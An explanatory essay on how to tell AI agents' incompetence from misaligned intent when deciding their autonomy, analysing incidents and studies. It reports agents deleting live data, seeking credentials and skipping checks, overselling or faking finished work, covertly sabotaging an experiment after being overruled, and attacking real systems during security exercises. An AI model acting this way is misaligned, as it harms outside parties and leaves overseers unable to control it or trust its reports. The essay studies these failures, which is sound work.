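# Incompetence and misaligned intent in deciding how much autonomy to give AI agents

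## The decision and the two kinds of failure

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Most current agents consist of a large language model, which produces text in response to text, and a layer of ordinary software around it. The model receives a goal and writes a command, such as one to search a folder or send a message. The software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. This repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or some limit stops it. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

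A chatbot's answer affects the world only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent acts directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, rates the reliability risks of agents as higher because people have fewer chances to intervene. It adds that failure rates rise as tasks get longer.

Anyone who puts an agent to work has to decide how much it may do alone. Two different worries affect that decision. The agent may be unreliable at the job, or it may be working towards something its principal does not want.

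### Autonomy as a set of permissions

An agent's autonomy is the set of actions it may take without a person approving them first. The principal chooses that set or accepts someone else's default. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. They grade it by the user's role, from an operator who commands each step to an observer who only watches. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise argues that an assessment of an agent's capability should inform its level of autonomy but not determine it. An agent can have few or many permissions at any level of capability.

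Permissions differ in reversibility, in blast radius (how much an action can damage if it goes wrong), in how long they last and in the human approval they require. A company that wants an agent to tidy its files might grant something like this:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Blast radius | Duration | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List file names and dates | Nothing to undo | Disclosure only | Standing | None |
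| Move files to a holding folder | Yes, in minutes | One team, briefly | This job | None |
| Delete files on the shared drive | Only from a backup | Several teams | This job | Once, for the whole batch |
| Delete files on the live servers | Only if a backup survives | The company and its customers | Single use | Each time |

Strictly speaking, only the top two rows concern the agent's autonomy. The third comes close, because a person who approves 4,000 deletions with one click has not looked at most of them.

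Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate approval from reversibility, because whether an action can be undone depends on the tool and how hard the action is to roll back, not on a manager's signature. They use "autonomy" only for the human's role and "agency" for what the system can reach, on a scale that runs from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access and easily reversed drafts, to payments and final submissions. They argue that the two scales constrain each other because people correct an agent less when it works alone, so its reach has to shrink to what it can handle reliably. This argument is about error and has little bearing on an agent that handles everything reliably but has the wrong aim.

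### One deletion, told twice

Incompetence is an agent's failure to do what it is trying to do for its principal, through error, misunderstanding or inconsistency. Misaligned intent is behaviour that is organised towards an outcome the principal does not want and that persists when obstacles and circumstances change. The two differ in how the behaviour responds when somebody changes the surroundings. Words like "trying" and "aim" describe a pattern in what the agent does, as when an engineer says that a thermostat is trying to hold a room at 20 degrees, and do not imply consciousness.

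Suppose the company gives its agent permission to delete files and tells it to clear out old and duplicate ones. The next morning, the live customer database is gone.

In the version where the deletion is a mistake, an engineer had moved the database into a folder called "orders_old" two years earlier and never renamed the folder. The files in it carried old dates because the database wrote its recent changes somewhere else. The agent read the name and the dates, classed the folder as stale and deleted it. A better name, or a note in the folder reading "live, do not touch", would have saved the database.

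In the other version, the agent has for some weeks been running a process on the company's servers that nobody asked for. The customer database also holds the job records that an administrator's script uses each night to find and shut down unauthorised processes. The tidying job gives the agent delete rights, and it deletes the database to keep its process running. A note reading "live, do not touch" would have made no difference, because the agent's decision didn't depend on thinking the folder was stale. The agent would have deleted a spreadsheet instead if the job records had been kept there.

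The example is invented, but agents have deleted real production databases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists one case involving the coding company Replit and another involving the coding tool Cursor. The same ambiguity is the hardest problem for *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that searches public reports for signs of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals. It uses almost the same case as an illustration. An agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may have a conflicting objective, or it may have misread or forgotten its instructions. When in doubt, the study's scoring defaults to ordinary error. Some cases fall in between, such as an agent that recognises the database as live and deletes it anyway to finish tidying.

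### The same damage and two forecasts

At first, it hardly matters whether incompetence or misaligned intent caused the failure. Either way, orders are missing, customers cannot log in, and somebody is looking for a backup. But the cause affects what the company should expect next.

How often a mistake recurs depends on the task, including how many folders have misleading names, how clear the instructions are and how many steps the job takes. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes live data in one tidying job out of 10,000, and the company and its subsidiaries run 20,000 such jobs a year. If the jobs are independent, the expected number of deletions is two a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000, or about 86 per cent, and roughly 98 years out of 100 will have five or fewer. Doubling the number of jobs doubles the expected number of deletions, and renaming the misleading folders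 reduces it. Past experience is a good guide as long as the work stays the same.

The expected number of purposeful deletions is roughly the product of three things: the probability that the agent has an aim that deleting the database would serve, the number of occasions on which it would have reason and be able to delete it, and the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the probability of the aim is 1 in 100, there are 400 such occasions in the year, and half of attempts succeed, the expected number is again two (0.01 × 400 × 0.5). But if the agent has the aim, every copy of it does too, so the company faces a 99% chance of no purposeful deletions and a 1% chance of about 200. In practice, somebody would switch the agent off after the first few, unless the attempts all came at once or nobody could trace them to the agent.

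These figures are made up for illustration. Two forecasts with the same average can require quite different preparations. If the worry is mistakes, a year of 20,000 clean jobs is solid evidence of a low error rate. But if the worry is intent, and the agent had no delete rights that year, the clean jobs provide very little evidence, and the full risk may appear on the day the company grants those rights, even though the agent hasn't changed.

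Mistakes also require access, since an agent without delete rights cannot delete anything by accident. But a confused agent reaches the live database only when its work happens to lead there, while an agent with its own aim can look for an opportunity and wait for one.

Several groups break the risk into much the same factors. Bengio and colleagues cover reliability failures and loss of control in separate chapters, and they say loss of control depends on an AI's capabilities, its propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that offers access and opportunity. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sorts the evidence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* under means, motive and opportunity, where opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards in place.

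Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the multiplication in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. Drawing on criminology, they used 29 tasks to score 13 language models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, so a low score on any one lowers the combined score. They ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when the agent both reached the harmful objective and got past a monitor. Across the models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, and 0.57 for individual scenarios. Capability alone did not explain the pattern, since GPT-5.2 failed relatively rarely despite having a capability score similar to Gemini 3 Pro's.

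This is decent evidence that the ingredients combine as they do in the sum, but weaker evidence about real deployments, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario out of the same traits that their score measures. A simulation also cannot supply the probability that a company's own agent has an unwanted aim, which is the number the company would most like to have.

### Three decisions

The company in the example must decide what the agent may do, how to monitor it, and how much money to set aside or insurance to buy in case it fails. Incompetence and misaligned intent affect each of these decisions differently.

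Safin and Balta regard an agent with read-only access and almost no supervision as viable even under strict compliance rules, because it cannot alter any record. That seems right for mistakes, but an agent with an aim of its own could still use read access to learn where the job records are, or leave something out of the briefings that its human readers act on. An agent that deletes those records out of confusion does nothing to hide the deletion, so a plain log of its commands will usually show what happened. An agent that gains from staying unnoticed may choose actions that look like tidying. Multiplying the error rate by the cost of repair gives a usable first estimate of the loss from mistakes, but misaligned intent may have no such rate, and the estimate would then depend on judgement about a scenario that has not yet occurred.

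Some measures protect against both kinds of failure. A holding folder that keeps every deleted file for 30 days would have saved the database in either story, provided the agent had no permission to empty it. For many other choices, it matters which failure the company has in mind.

### Where the distinction comes from

AI safety writing has distinguished trying from succeeding since at least 2018, when the researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and skill. An assistant that buys apples for somebody who prefers oranges is still aligned if it believed the person wanted apples. Christiano later settled on the narrower name "intent alignment", and in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP he described the opposite case as a system working at cross purposes to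 the people it serves. The agent that trusted the folder name was aligned by this definition, even though it made a mistake.

Christiano conceded from the start that the definition was imprecise and that nobody quite knew how to apply a word like "intention" to an AI system. Critics asked how to distinguish an agent that is wrong about what a person wants from one that is pursuing something else. A definition based on behaviour partly answers them, because one can correct the agent's information and see whether its conduct changes. This test works well for the folder with the misleading name, but less well for an agent that is deeply and persistently wrong about what its principal wants.

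Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) turns the distinction into a plan of work by dividing the risks of advanced AI according to the kind of remedy each needs. Harm is misalignment if the system knowingly causes it against its developer's intent, and a mistake if the system does not know that harm will follow. For example, an agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper defines "knowing" broadly. Harm counts as misalignment if the reason for it lies within the model or its training, even when the model could not put that reason into words. It counts as a mistake if the reason lies in surroundings the model had no information about, as when the system tells a joke about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral.

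This is broader than misaligned intent as defined above. It includes a loan-screening model biased against minority applicants, even though such a model need not be steering towards anything. Shah and colleagues also say that their categories overlap.

They treat the two differently because a mistake has no adversary behind it. Ordinary safety engineering therefore works for mistakes. Developers can make the system more capable, keep it out of situations with extreme stakes, run its actions through a safety check, and deploy it in stages. With misalignment, the AI itself is the adversary, so they borrow from computer security and treat the system as an untrusted insider. They judge severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misalignment and leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. A company should be slow to copy that ranking, because by "severe" they mean harm to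 humanity on a significant scale. Losing a customer database could put a small firm out of business, but it falls far below that bar.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, makes a similar distinction between an agent's failure to perform as expected and its pursuit of a goal by means that no reasonable user intended. It discusses an agent that used blackmail to avoid going offline, a failure that "was not one of intelligence or capability".

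If that is so, more capability will not fix the problem and might make it worse. The paper *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) contrasts harms from incompetence with harms from misdirected competence. Someone worried about incompetence will see work that reduces hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence, as progress, but someone worried about a capable system with the wrong goals may object to the same work because it makes the system more competent. In the company's case, a better model would be less likely to be misled by a folder called "orders_old", and better at working out which database holds the job records.

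Jha and colleagues make a conceptual argument for this tension but have not measured it. They propose future experiments on how often fixes for hallucination also strengthen the abilities needed for scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals). They also accept that some measures, such as outside evaluation of models, can help against both kinds of harm.

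## Cases between an honest mistake and a goal of the agent's own

The story of the deleted database included the agent's reasons, but after a real incident, investigators have a list of commands, some text the model wrote along the way, and the damage. Many failures also fit neither version of the story, in which the agent either made an honest mistake or pursued a goal of its own.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

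Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second AI model takes over approving the agent's riskier commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

The first cause on the list is overeager behaviour. The agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but it takes steps the user would not approve, such as using a password it happened to find or deleting something that was in the way. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how much its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or a colleague's work for its own. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent reads them while working and switches to the attacker's task. The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.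 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it checks every model for it before release.

An honest mistake is a case of incompetence, and a misaligned model has misaligned intent. Prompt injection and overeagerness fit these categories less well. An agent under prompt injection steers towards an outcome its principal does not want, and may keep going when something gets in its way, but the aim comes from an outsider and disappears when the planted text is removed. An overeager agent is often very good at the job and works towards the result the user asked for, but the way it pursues that result causes harm.

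Anthropic designed auto mode to block a dangerous action whatever its cause. It tuned the checks to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from its own testing.

### Sorting the logged examples

Some of these examples come from an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a piece of software. The agent listed the branches on a server shared with colleagues, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

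Anthropic attributes a deletion of this kind to overeagerness, but it also says that the model misinterpreted the instruction, which sounds like a mistake. Both descriptions fit the commands the agent ran. The agent may have taken "branches" to include the remote ones and never considered another reading, or it may have noticed that the request was vague and gone ahead because asking would have delayed the job.

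The same doubt applies to an agent that a user told to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, found no exact match and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Guessing at a name is an ordinary error, but the agent could have known that it was guessing, and a careful assistant would have asked the user.

Two other entries are harder to explain as misunderstandings. When a system refused its credentials halfway through a task, one agent began to search systematically through settings and configuration files for other access keys. Another agent tried to release a piece of software, failed an automatic check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. Each agent looked for a way past a barrier it had just met, which is some evidence that it knew the barrier was there. It might still have misjudged what the barrier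 was for, as a programmer might when skipping a check they think is broken.

In all of the entries, the agent acted without permission. Auto mode's rules treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This standard makes the examples much easier to judge because it depends on what the user said and what the agent did, but it leaves open why the agent did it.

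### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four categories of further cases, this time involving other people's computers. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

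In the case that drew most attention, Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a vague assignment to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's account at length, reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a form for sending tips to the police. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

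The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic, quoted by Bot Mutiny, said the model was apparently "only producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The company added that further analysis might change this view.

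That reading is plausible. A false witness normally wants to be believed, and nothing in the published account suggests that the model had any use for that. It also did not get around any restriction. But "honest mistake" fits badly too, because the model made up a sighting and sent it to a real police department. It most likely treated a live form as an exercise, and an instruction not to submit forms might well have prevented this, though even that is uncertain. Fortune reports a separate case in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government site instead of stopping before submission, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, mentions visa forms that Claude models filed during tests.

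The server and data cases took far more skill. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool while working on a scientific analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, the model found a script on the university's server that would return any requested file. It used the script to fetch the script's own code, found a flaw in it and exploited that flaw to run commands on the server. In the data case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. It took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

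Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude, unable to complete a task as given, "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Misaligned intent also involves persistence in the face of obstacles, but persistence alone doesn't establish it, and here the agent was persisting with the job it had been given. Whether overeager behaviour counts as working towards something the principal does not want depends on how much of the method is included in the description of the outcome. The researcher wanted statistics and got them, but presumably did not want statistics obtained by taking data without paying.

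### Training that rewards the look of success

In defining overeager behaviour, Anthropic assumes that the agent is "genuinely trying to help". A rival explanation is that the agent has learned to produce what looks like a finished job.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, draws mostly on its author's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks whose results are hard to check, the models often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while reporting that they had finished. Given a small research project that included reproducing a published paper, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without reporting it. On very difficult tasks that ran for a long time without supervision, the models often cheated, and their write-ups did not make this clear.

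The post calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the AI tries to look successful even when this harms other goals. The suspected cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and whatever led to high scores is strengthened. If the grader cannot distinguish thorough work from work that only looks thorough, training strengthens both. Skipping a difficult part may even score better than attempting it and visibly failing. Redwood Research suspects that overeagerness, such as using access keys the agent should have left alone, has a related or similar cause.

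Two observations in the post suggest that the models were not simply unable to do the work. When the author asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not, so it had that information in some form. The models also responded differently to different checkers, which inability alone would not explain. They often answered an AI reviewer's complaint with excuses, such as nonexistent time limits, but a mere hint from a human user had much more effect.

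The evidence is one experienced user's impressions of how models handled unusually hard tasks, and Anthropic has since replaced those models. The author says it is unclear in many of the examples how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. He thinks it reflects a jumble of drives and rules of thumb that did well in training, helped along by motivated reasoning, rather than a coherent misaligned goal or deliberate sabotage.

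Ozy Brennan argues more broadly, in Thing of Things' *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, that many errors people take as proof of an AI's stupidity are things it learned to do because training rewarded them. Hallucination is one example. If a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, then a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model trained on that scheme will guess rather than admit ignorance. Brennan gives the same explanation for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with and flatter the user) and for coding agents that rewrite a test so that their code passes.

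Brennan's main example in Thing of Things is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim or to interpret what its camera shows. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because every soldier in its training data wore a hat and no civilian did, and the child was wearing one. The drone that can't aim kills only by coincidence, and Brennan considers it much safer than the one that shoots people in hats.

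The drone in the example may have learned that "hats mean soldiers", which is a faulty way of recognising its target, or it may have learned to "shoot people in hats". It would behave identically in both cases, on the training data and on the day of the shooting. The difference would show if the drone received a reliable signal that the person is a civilian, which would stop it in the first case but not in the second.

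When a user can easily check the work, an agent that wants to help and one that only wants to appear helpful will act the same way, so good conduct on such tasks supports both explanations equally. Their behavior is more likely to differ when checking is hard. In the earlier example of the agent that skipped a failed check before releasing software, an agent that wanted the release to work would want to know why the check had failed, while one that only needed to report a completed release would not. Skipping the check is slight evidence of apparent-success-seeking, although an agent that thought the check was faulty would have done the same. A company that calls its agent well-intentioned is therefore predicting how the agent will behave on work the company cannot easily inspect.

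### The case that the distinction is ill-defined

Brennan's essay drew an objection from a reader, who asked why any deviation from ideal behaviour, including that of old-fashioned buggy code, would not then count as misalignment. Gerrit Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, has turned a similar worry into an argument. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reasons roughly as follows:

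1. To call a system misaligned is to say that it departs from what somebody intended.
2. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or a result the person would have endorsed.
3. Unless somebody fixes the relevant intention beforehand, people can reconstruct it once they know how things turned out, and almost any harm can then pass for "unintended".
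4. The harm cannot settle the question by itself. An aligned system may cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.
5. So anyone who infers misalignment from bad results is using the word as a catch-all explanation for failure, and nobody can test the claim independently.

If all the remote branches the agent deleted were dead, the user is pleased and nobody records an incident. The same command becomes an action the user never intended if one of the branches held a colleague's unfinished work.

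Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, citing negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers later caused severe harm, that system would count as misaligned decades afterwards under a test based on consequences, even though everybody had welcomed its work.

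This is good advice for companies that use agents, and they can follow it fairly easily. A written list of permissions is a target fixed in advance, and Großmann accepts that such narrow targets can be specified. But the list only determines whether an action was allowed, and an agent can break it through confusion as easily as on purpose.

That gap matters because his argument about what users intend also applies to agents. Distinguishing incompetence from misaligned intent depends on knowing the agent's aim, which is as hidden as a user's. A deletion could result from several different aims or from no aim at all, so an investigator can choose whichever explanation suits them.

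One option is to assess risk without distinguishing incompetence from misaligned intent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a category called "dangerous capabilities" for harm that could come from misuse, misalignment or accident. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from this category within five years at 21.5 per cent if current practices continue. A government can use such a figure to rank risks without knowing the cause, but it would be less useful to a company choosing between giving an agent clearer instructions and monitoring it for concealment.

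### Defining intent by what changes the behaviour

The argument's weak step is generalising from one outcome to all behaviour. An agent's conduct across many slightly different situations may reveal an aim even though a single deletion does not. Misaligned intent, as defined earlier, is a pattern in that conduct, so people can check for it without looking inside the agent, and a claim that an agent has it can turn out false.

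Each of the four causes predicts different responses when somebody changes the agent's information, its route or its task:

| Cause | Correct the agent's information | Close the route it took | Withdraw the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | It stops | It has no special reason to find another route | It stops |
| Overeager behaviour | It may carry on, since it lacked permission and not facts | It looks for another way to finish the task | It stops |
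| Prompt injection | It stops once the planted text is gone | It may look for another way to do the attacker's task | It may carry on |
| Misaligned model | It carries on | It looks for another way to its own goal | It carries on if it can |

The last column separates an overeager agent from a misaligned one. If the researcher cancels the statistics project, an overeager agent has no more use for the database. Testing for apparent-success-seeking also requires varying how closely somebody will check the result and seeing whether the quality of the work changes accordingly.

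Anthropic has begun to run such tests on Claude models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It restarted the models from points partway through the recorded incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when added clues indicated that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5, which had kept writing that it was in a simulation, carried on as the signs of a real target grew clearer and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Neither model had departed from its assigned exercise, but they differed in how readily better information changed their conduct.

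A simulated case illustrates the bottom row of the table. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as a research agent in a fictional AI laboratory. The agent had objected to an experiment, but the project lead overruled it and restricted its right to post. It reasoned that if it cancelled the run openly, staff would restart it. It then placed a file of zeros where the program would load it instead of the approved data, let the run finish, and reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Confusion explains very little of this behaviour, because the agent knew the instructions, could have refused, and acted covertly after its open objection failed.

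The model interfered 19 times in 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and had refined the scenario by testing it on this model and others, and because in 12 of the runs the model's output mentioned that the situation might be a test.

Most of the other models blocked or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs. Anthropic's list has no name for this behavior, which was neither overeager, because the agents were acting on an objection of their own, nor scheming, because they hid nothing. It is misaligned intent by the definition used here, since the agents worked against their principal's decision, but it would show up in an ordinary log.

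Besides having trouble with deep and persistent misconceptions, the behavioural definition requires somebody to say which outcome the agent is thought to be pursuing, and a loose enough description of that outcome will fit any record of behaviour. If Redwood Research is right about the jumble of drives, many agents will also respond to some changes and resist others, which makes intent a matter of degree. The term still has meaning, because people can check whether an agent will look for another route if they close one, whatever they call that behaviour.

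Anthropic recommends blocking a dangerous action whatever caused it, while Lynch and colleagues argue that a model that overlooks a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and proceeds. These recommendations are compatible, because the action should be blocked in either case but its cause affects what the agent does next. After an honest mistake, blocking the action once and explaining why will often be enough. An overeager agent that cannot use one access key may start looking for another, so the block has to cover keys it has not yet found.

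## Telling confusion from intent after an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic said Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises mainly because a test was badly configured. Six weeks later, after more work on largely the same traces (records of an agent's actions and messages during a task), it found two forms of misalignment and revised its explanation.

### The first diagnosis

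On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation.

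All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a standard kind of security test. The agent is given a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told the agent in its instructions that it had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The instructions also didn't limit where the agent could look for the flag.

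Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The models had false information about their surroundings, wrote that they were in a simulation, and had been assigned to attack the target. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company.

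A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the internet was real. The full assessment, which followed on 9 September, called these problems biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this may cause harm. It also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million traces found no others as severe.

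The company now regrets having made strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### What each model knew and did

Claude Opus 4.7's target in a capture-the-flag exercise was fictional but had almost the same name as a real company. After about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, the model found the real company's website. It noted that the site and its users were real but assumed that the exercise covered the company. It copied user records, deleted an account and stopped only when it lost access. Three other runs of the exercise also ended in attacks on that company.

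Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that it was probably on a simulated internet. It took more than 1,000 further actions to get an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

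The third model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the exercise shut that machine down after 24 hours. It ran many tests to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system it took for another contestant's target. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

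In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target. It tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it entered an outsider's system and read one person's private information. It never called its surroundings simulated, but it nearly always described the systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this case in less depth than the others.

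All four models had a false belief, either about what was real or about what they were allowed to attack. An honest mistake explains the harm if that belief caused the attack, but if the model would have attacked anyway, the belief was an excuse or made no difference.

### Reading the agent's notes and asking it questions

Models like these write working notes, called a chain of thought, before each action. Anthropic started by reading the notes alongside the actions. In its notes, Mythos 5 treated what came back from the internet as part of the simulation for 72 per cent of its actions and did not address whether it was real for 27 per cent. It clearly labelled a result as real in only three cases. When outside security scanners ran its package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anyone who takes the notes at face value will see a confused agent, as Anthropic did in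 July, but models do not write down everything that affects what they do.

The researchers next questioned the models by cutting the trace at a chosen point, inserting a question as though a person had interrupted, and collecting many answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, it acknowledged in as many as 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. Over the same period the model had met more and more signs that it was on the real internet, so an agent weighing the evidence fairly should have acknowledged the possibility more often.

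The share of answers acknowledging possible harm also rose, from 13 to 27 per cent, when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent when challenged and carried on.

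Opus 4.7 was more straightforward. It said that the company was real 89 per cent of the time and that it had permission 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked who had granted that permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. It may have known this all along, but it raised the question of permission in its notes in only 1.5 per cent of reruns, which fits better with its never having thought about it until asked. Some of the concessions may also be due to how the question was worded, since Anthropic found that a pointed question often got a different answer from a vague one.

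An agent's own account is weak evidence because an agent that made an honest mistake will say it thought the target was part of the exercise, and so will an agent that needed an excuse. Mythos 5's account also persuaded one of Anthropic's monitoring models that its actions were permitted. Anthropic still trusts notes and answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most practice interpreting them. This trust is easier to defend when researchers compare answers given under different conditions, as with the private note, because the comparison is informative even if none of the answers is sincere.

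### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

Mythos 5 might have been unable to tell a real system from a simulated one. To check, Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident to a new copy of Mythos 5 that had seen nothing else from the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system, compared with about 1 per cent in the notes from the incident. For the internal research model, during the period when it was testing its surroundings, the figures were 66 per cent for the copies and 31 per cent for the original.

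Some of this gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read the instruction about having no internet access. An agent that trusts that instruction has grounds for treating an ambiguous result as simulated. The copies were also answering a direct question, while the original model was writing notes about how to get the flag. But these differences are a weaker excuse for Mythos 5 than for the internal model, because Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. It could plainly recognise the evidence, so it failed in how it used that ability during a long task.

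The internal model usually reached the same conclusion when Anthropic replayed its deliberation, deciding in 75 per cent of replays that the internet was simulated. When asked afterwards whether its reasoning had been biased, it always conceded that it had, at least in part, and in 28 per cent of answers it accepted that the environment was real.

### Rerunning the incident with edited evidence

If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models partway through with edited evidence, and repeated the test many times for each edit. In the longer reruns, another AI model simulated the outside systems' replies, so nothing reached the real internet.

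| Model and moment | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Nothing | Acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns |
| | Added signs that the internet was real | Wrote far more often that the target might be real (88%, up from 11%), but acted just as often |
| | Added a flat statement that the system was live and not a replica | Never uploaded the package by its original route; looked for a simulated route in 22% |
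| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Nothing | Engaged with the company's site in 69% |
| | Added a record showing an established business | 67% |
| | Added a notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model, on recognising a real company | Nothing | Backed off within ten actions in 5.5% |
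| | Made the company look fictitious | 0% |
| | Started the model's notes with a statement that the company was real | 100% |

The Opus 4.7 results are consistent with the model being mistaken about what it was permitted to do and making very little effort to check. More proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model already believed it was.

The Mythos 5 results are the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. The added signs changed what the model wrote about its surroundings but not what it did, so belief in a simulation cannot have been the main cause of the attack. The internal model's reruns also weaken Anthropic's other reassurance from July, that the model's decision to stop had looked like good judgement. The model stopped in about one rerun in 18, although a model with a small chance of stopping at each step may well stop eventually.

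In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. An agent determined to ignore the limits would not have stopped so often at first, and one that had merely lacked the information should still have used it three turns later. The result looks more like momentum, in which the agent's recent activity outweighs the instruction.

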